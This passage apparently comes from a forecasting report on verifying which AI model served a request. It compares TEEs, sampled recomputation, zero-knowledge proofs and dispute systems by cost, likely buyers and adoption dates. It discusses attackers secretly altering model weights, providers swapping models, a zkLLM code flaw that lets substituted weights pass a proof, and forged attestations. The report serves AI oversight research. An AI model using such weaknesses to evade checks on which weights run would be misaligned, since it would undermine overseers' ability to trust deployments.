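Razzaq notes that FlashProve uses the same family of proofs as Starknet, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum. Ethereum's record therefore shows that proofs of this kind can become much cheaper within a year when several teams compete on the same task.

This pace is unlikely to carry over to AI, however. Ethereum's provers imitate a general-purpose processor one instruction at a time, which left much waste to remove. FlashProve, Attestable and Sable already use methods designed for neural networks, so they probably have less to remove. Ethereum's teams also compare their results on a public site, whereas Xia and colleagues list a shared benchmark for AI proofs as an open problem.

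The economics of proving a block and proving a chat reply differ even more. If 10,000 computers would otherwise rerun a block, one proof saves work even when it takes thousands of times as much computation as running the block once. A chat reply usually has one reader, so a proof is cheaper than a rerun only if r is below about 1. The limits on a block also keep its computation roughly constant while provers improve, whereas AI developers can respond to cheaper computing with larger models and longer contexts, and the speed of inference keeps changing too.

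Security requirements may also limit how fast proving can get. After meeting its speed target, the Ethereum Foundation turned to security and set a goal of 128-bit security by the end of 2026. Some of the assumptions that had made the proofs fast and small had turned out to be wrong. AI provers that rely on similar assumptions may also have to become slower.

### Methods with little room to fall

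TEEs already cost so little that further progress can hardly matter. With patched software, they usually lose 1 to 8% on Blackwell, so eliminating that loss would lower a provider's bill by at most 8%. The percentage lost could also rise again with faster chips, as it did on the B300. Developers have repeatedly recovered such losses with software, so the most important factor is how soon the patches reach standard releases.

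Repeatable inference has more room to improve. The extra time it takes fell from 58–98% with Verde's RepOps in early 2025 to 4–17% with Detent in November 2026. Further progress could bring the extra time close to zero, because the calculations are the same and only their order has to be fixed. Repeatability would make recomputation more exact but would not make the second run cheaper.

The ratio for recomputation is more likely to rise than fall. For a request with P prompt tokens and O reply tokens, and decode k times as slow as prefill,

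r = (P + O) / (P + k·O).

For the average request, r rises from 0.77 at k = 4 to 0.91 at k = 2, and it would reach 1 if decode became as fast as prefill.

When it works well, speculative decoding removes part of the advantage that a checker has over the original run. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. vLLM (2026) tested five ways of drafting on AMD GPUs and found that the effect on throughput varied with the model, the type of text and how many drafts the large model accepted.

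In dollars, recomputation still gets cheaper at about the same rate as inference, since both run the same model. The checker may also be able to use cheaper or idle machines. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary CPU, as Cankaya's program does, and adds no work for the provider. This emulation takes more computing time than rerunning the model on a GPU, so it helps most when the checker tests a small sample and can wait for the result.

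## Forecast of which method becomes routine for frontier models, and when

The best guess is that ordinary business customers will be able to buy TEE-protected access to a frontier model in 2028, and that outside auditors will rerun random samples of a leading lab's traffic from 2029. Zero-knowledge proofs will probably not be in routine use before the mid-2030s. This order depends partly on cost, but also on who wants verification and what they will put up with to get it.

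### Four kinds of buyer

AI labs have the most immediate use for verification, because an insider or intruder could alter a model after training. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its security targets, lists a goal from 2 April 2026 to build a prototype by 30 September that ties outputs to a specific set of weights. The company feared that very sophisticated attackers might modify its models to sabotage its work or serve their own goals. On 19 October Anthropic announced that the prototype ran on production inference. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

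Anthropic hasn't published what the prototype costs to run. It now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because it thinks several methods can give the assurance it wants, and the change suggests a preference for cheap ones. A lab doesn't need to hide its weights from its own checkers, so they can rerun one request in 100 using less than 1% of the lab's computing.

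Outside evaluators want to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists METR, Apollo and SecureBio among these evaluators and describes such groups as short of resources. If a provider swaps the model on 0.1% of requests, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one swap. At 6,000 tokens per check, the evaluator would need to verify 18 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, proving those tokens would cost about $740 at FlashProve's price per parameter, while rerunning them would cost about $10. Even a poorly funded evaluator can afford either, so the obstacle is access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators, including how to fund them.

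Customers of resellers will tolerate the least overhead, since most of them chose a reseller to save money. They can audit an endpoint's behaviour for less than five cents, and providers that use TEEs carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. Large companies with confidential data are better customers, but there is little evidence yet of what they will pay. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November and has not announced a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The same article describes an Anthropic scheme from September that keeps business customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, so customers pay only their cloud provider's storage and traffic fees. The scheme doesn't show which model ran, but free data protection may make it harder for others to sell assurance at double the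 price.

Governments might need verification to check an agreement to slow AI development. Razzaq says a regulator could do this with FlashProve by confirming that hardware is serving inference and so is not being used for something else. A government that feared a rival's secret training run would probably accept far more than 10% overhead, but it would also distrust the rival's hardware. The AViD summary says attestations from chips inside a hostile state's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own, and suggests adding sensors that measure power use from outside.

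The AViD summary mentions only research funding, such as quick grants from the organizers and a $10,000 honorarium for winning proposals to the Institute for Progress. Government demand is therefore still hypothetical, but it could appear suddenly, because a single agreement between two countries would create it.

### How earlier forecasts fared

In February 2026, Pal and colleagues wrote that zero-knowledge checks were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, which made them "infeasible for large models". That figure was already old, since it came from zkLLM, published in 2024. In November 2026, FlashProve proved a 400-billion-parameter model at a ratio between 72 and 94. The conclusion that these checks are impractical has held up better than the figure, since no lab plans to deploy proofs.

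At the AViD workshop in May, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers had narrowed the gap between proving and inference over two years. The workshop's organizers concluded that real-time proofs for frontier models were increasingly plausible "in coming years". FlashProve may already meet this standard, depending on what "real-time" means. It proves a single request at 17 tokens a second, faster than most people read, but the proof arrives about a minute after the reply.

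Of these forecasts, only Anthropic's target has a date, and the company says it met that target. To do so, it widened the goal from proofs to any method that gives high assurance. This may be the most useful precedent for a forecast, because it suggests that an organization that wants verified inference will take the cheapest method that meets its needs.

A related security forecast was too pessimistic. In May, Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the internet would be feasible for it within one or two years. By October, it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Four statements from one fast-moving year are limited evidence, but technical progress was faster than expected in at least two of the four cases, and none led to a commercial product.

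### Dates from a steady decline

If r starts at r₀ and halves every T months, it reaches a target r* after

T × log₂(r₀ / r*) months.

FlashProve's r is 72 to 94, so r must halve 6.2 to 6.6 times to reach 1 and 9.5 to 9.9 times to reach 0.1. The table starts from FlashProve's release on 2 November 2026. Its second column shows how quickly proving speed would have to double if inference speed doubled every year.

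| r halves every | Proving speed must double every | r = 1 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.4 months | May–June 2028 | March–April 2029 |
| 6 months | 4.0 months | December 2029–February 2030 | July–October 2031 |
| 9 months | 5.1 months | June–October 2031 | December 2033–March 2034 |
| 12 months | 6.0 months | January–May 2033 | April–September 2036 |

The record since 2024 fits the nine-month row best. The leading provers doubled in speed every five to six months, which gives a halving time of about nine months if inference keeps improving at its recent pace. A six-month halving time is possible but would require faster progress in proving, slower progress in inference, or both. For a three-month halving time, AI provers would have to improve about as fast as Ethereum's provers did in 2025, which is unlikely.

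Comparing the wrong systems would make the trend look much faster than it is. Attestable is almost 8,000 times as fast per token as zkPyTorch was about a year earlier, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* warns that this ratio does not measure progress.

### What frontier conditions add

FlashProve's ratio comes from requests of 1,024 tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) says that long conversations with AI agents now dominate production inference, and its benchmark uses contexts of a million tokens.

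Solberg's prices for Sable allow a rough estimate of how r changes with longer texts. Proving four sequences of 4,096 tokens costs $10.70 per million tokens, while proving one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total length, costs $16.90. The extra $6.20 presumably comes from attention, whose cost per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 140,000 tokens, a typical input for a coding agent, proving would cost about $79 per million tokens, or about seven times the price for short texts. Serving would also get more expensive, since the arithmetic per token would slightly more than double for a model like Qwen2.5-32B. The ratio would therefore rise about threefold, which would take between one and two more halvings to offset. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, since Sable runs out of memory at 32,000 tokens.

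The estimate also assumes that the prover handles an agent's whole session without restarting at each turn, which no published system can yet do at this length.

Floating-point serving is a harder problem for default use than for the others. If a provable version of the model takes s times as much GPU time as the ordinary one, the provider has to satisfy

s + r ≤ 1.1,

with r still measured against ordinary serving. At s = 1.04, the least extra time that Detent needs for repeatable arithmetic, r has to fall to 0.06 instead of 0.1. At s = 2, roughly the slowdown Solberg's figures suggest for integers, default use is impossible even with free proofs.

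Secret weights and random token sampling matter much less. FlashProve already handles the first and Sable the second, and neither seems to add much overhead, though someone still has to combine the two methods.

Larger models may take longer to prove. FlashProve seems to spend 52 seconds per batch on the weights. If that time grows with the total number of parameters, it would be about 200 seconds for a model with 1.6 trillion, and the provider would have to prove about a hundred requests together to spend as little time per request on the weights as FlashProve does with 24.

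Model size should matter little for TEEs if Vera Rubin's confidential mode is as fast as NVIDIA promises. The variety of chips may be a greater obstacle. Willison quotes an Anthropic co-founder as saying that the company now trains and serves Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD. Anthropic would need a suitable protected mode on all four to put all of Claude's traffic inside TEEs. An auditor who reruns requests faces a similar problem, because different chips round numbers differently. A proof avoids this rounding problem if all four families can run the same integer model.

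Allowing for these conditions, the median date for a proof system that reaches r = 1 on a frontier-scale model is 2031, with an 80% range of 2028 to 2039. The probability is 3% by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2029 and 62% by the end of 2032. For r = 0.1, the median is 2036 and the probabilities by the same dates are 1%, 6% and 25%. The r = 0.1 probabilities are lower than the extrapolation alone would suggest because a proof system has to commit to many of a run's intermediate values, which in the random-path system could take up to 40% as long as prefill. Designers would have to avoid most of that work to fit the whole proof into 10%.

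Low overhead doesn't bring immediate adoption. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured overhead below 7% for typical requests in a TEE. OpenAI's test with selected customers started about two years later and is still in alpha. Proofs will probably face a similar delay, or a longer one if TEEs and reruns have already satisfied most buyers.

### What counts as routine

The forecast concerns methods in regular service, so a fast laboratory result is not enough. An entry comes true when a provider has met all of these conditions for 90 days:

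- The model ranks among the world's ten most capable on a widely used public index when the service begins.
- The method handles randomly sampled replies and contexts of at least 30,000 tokens. For default use, it handles every request that the public service accepts.
- The evidence identifies the model's weights through a commitment, a hash or a trusted copy, and somebody outside the provider can check it.
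- For default and sampled use, a public measurement shows that the provider's total cost rises by at most 10% compared with a well-tuned ordinary server. For opt-in use, any business customer can order the service, and the bill at most doubles.
- For sampled use, the checker draws at least one request in 10,000, after the provider has committed to its answers.

Opt-in use depends on the customer's bill, because a provider with a large markup could sell proofs for less than double the price long before r reaches 1. Anthropic's internal prototype doesn't count, since nobody outside the company checks its results. A rerun inside a TEE counts as recomputation. A dispute system counts only if a challenger can trigger a penalty by showing that an answer is wrong.

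### The forecast

The probabilities are subjective judgments and don't come from any of the cited sources. The entries for proofs are based only partly on the extrapolation.

| Method | Use | Median year | 80% range | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Opt-in | 2028 | 2027–2031 | 45% | 82% | 93% |
| TEE | Default | 2033 | 2028–after 2045 | 3% | 20% | 45% |
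| TEE | Sampled | 2033 | 2028–after 2045 | 3% | 20% | 45% |
| Recomputation | Sampled | 2029 | 2027–2037 | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Recomputation | Opt-in | 2034 | 2028–after 2045 | 5% | 20% | 42% |
| Recomputation | Default | After 2045 | After 2045 | Below 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Sampled | 2035 | 2029–after 2045 | 2% | 12% | 35% |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Opt-in | 2036 | 2030–after 2045 | 1% | 8% | 30% |
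| Zero-knowledge proof | Default | After 2045 | 2034–after 2045 | Below 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Dispute system | Sampled | After 2045 | 2031–after 2045 | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| Dispute system | Opt-in | After 2045 | 2032–after 2045 | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| Dispute system | Default | After 2045 | 2037–after 2045 | Below 1% | 2% | 5% |

"After 2045" includes never.

The forecast for opt-in use of TEEs rests mainly on OpenAI's pilot. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company introduced the idea on 29 September and moved it into real use within two months. A general launch in 2027 is more likely than not, but the figure for 2027 is below half because the attestation might cover privacy without identifying the weights. Default use is less likely because a provider would have to cover every request on every type of chip and let outsiders inspect the serving code. Sampled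 use has the same figures as default use because a provider can't run only the sampled requests inside a TEE.

**Recomputation.** Sampled use is already cheap, and Anthropic has shown that a lab can check production outputs against its weights. An outsider would still need access to the logs and the model, which takes a contract or a law. Opt-in use comes later because few customers would pay an auditor to rerun a particular reply when the same auditor could monitor the whole service. Prefill cannot save enough on ordinary hardware to make default use cheap, so the 2% forecast allows only for a surprise such as nearly free idle machines.

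**Proofs.** Sampled proofs suit a regulator who isn't allowed to see the weights and doesn't trust the lab's auditor. That need is real but narrow, and the lab must also serve a model whose arithmetic it can prove. The opt-in entry is slightly lower because it requires a product that any business can buy. At FlashProve's price per parameter, proofs for a model with 100 billion active parameters would cost $41 per million tokens, against an assumed flagship price of $7. If the flagship price stayed at $7 and the cost of proving halved every six months, the two would be equal in early 2028. But flagship prices usually fall, which would delay that date, and the problem of long contexts is still unsolved. Default use needs r below 0.1 and almost no slowdown from provable arithmetic, and even then a TEE would probably be cheaper.

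**Dispute systems.** Dispute systems are most likely to become routine in sampled use, because random audits give challengers a steady income, but most buyers who trust an auditor won't need the dispute procedure as well. Opt-in disputes might suit bets or contracts settled by a model, though those services can use a smaller open model instead of a frontier one. To make disputes the default, a leading lab would have to give outside challengers access to its weights and stake money on every answer, and its customers would have to wait before relying on a reply.

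### The case for earlier dates

A single advance in proving could bring the projected date forward by years. TensorZKP's 36-fold speedup equals 5.2 halvings, or more than two and a half years at six months per halving. The same speedup for language models would cut r from 72 to 2. Xia and colleagues also list NoCap, a chip design for hash-based provers that runs a whole proof 586 times as fast as a 32-core processor. AI models that write and check provers may also speed up such advances.

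Demand could rise just as abruptly. Constantin connects FlashProve with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier of AI development. According to the AViD summary, leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly favoured a collective slowdown. If several labs or governments agreed on one, they would need evidence within months. They would presumably start with methods that already work, which would speed up the adoption of sampled recomputation more than that of proofs.

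### The case for later dates

TEEs already add almost no overhead, yet hardly anyone uses them, which suggests that other low-overhead methods will also be adopted slowly. Most users see no evidence that their provider cheats, and labs may prefer internal checks whose results they don't have to share. This is the best reason to doubt the 50% forecast for sampled recomputation becoming routine by 2029, because nothing technical prevents its use today.

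Another difficulty for proofs is that the buyers with the most money have alternatives. Labs and their chosen auditors can rerun the model, and large companies can use TEEs. New chips also speed up 4-bit inference far more than exact arithmetic, which could stop r from falling.

Provers may also become slower as researchers fix security flaws. Xia and colleagues found that in their refactored copy of the public zkLLM code, a proof still passes after someone changes only the weights. The flaw is in the code, not the published protocol, but it would allow the weight substitution that the proof is supposed to detect. Adding missing checks adds computing time, and one serious break in a widely used proof system could delay adoption by years.

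### Events that should move the forecast

The simplest way to check the extrapolation is to look at the best ratio published as of November 2027 for a large model with secret weights, measured against a well-tuned server. Starting from 72, that ratio would be 4.5 if r halves every three months, 18 if every six, 29 if every nine and 36 if every twelve. A result below 15 should move the median date for r = 1 earlier, to 2029 or 2030, and one above 40 should move it later, to about 2034.

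Some other events deserve a smaller adjustment, or one for a different method:

- OpenAI launches Private Inference for all business customers, with a price and a hash of the weights in the attestation. That would nearly settle the opt-in entry for TEEs. If the service is still in limited testing at the end of 2027, the median should move to 2030.
- Independent tests of a Vera Rubin rack show a loss below 9% on a model of more than a terabyte. Default use of TEEs by 2029 would rise from 20% to about 30%. A loss above 20% that software can't recover would halve the figure.
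- Researchers publish an attack that forges attestations on current hardware using only software. TEE dates should move later and those for recomputation earlier.
- Anthropic has promised to publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or an explanation of why it decided against one. A proposal that calls for outside checks on inference would make sampled recomputation more likely. One that relies only on counting chips or measuring power would make it slightly less likely.
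- A leading lab gives an outside evaluator complete request logs and a machine with the weights. That would raise the chance of sampled recomputation by 2029 to about 75%, even before the 90 days are over.
- The standard releases of vLLM and SGLang make repeatable arithmetic the default at a cost below 5%. Sampled recomputation and proofs should both move earlier, proofs by less, because they would still have to follow every rounding step.
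- A team proves an agent's session of 100,000 tokens without starting again at each turn. That would remove the main technical obstacle to opt-in proofs and should bring their median forward by about two years.
- Outsiders reproduce Attestable's speed. In August, according to noze, the company had released nothing that would let them try and had not named its proof system. Success would slightly strengthen confidence in the trend without changing its slope.
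- A court case or an incident report shows that someone secretly altered a leading lab's model in service. Every date for sampled and default use should move earlier, since the labs would then have a loss to compare with the cost of checking.
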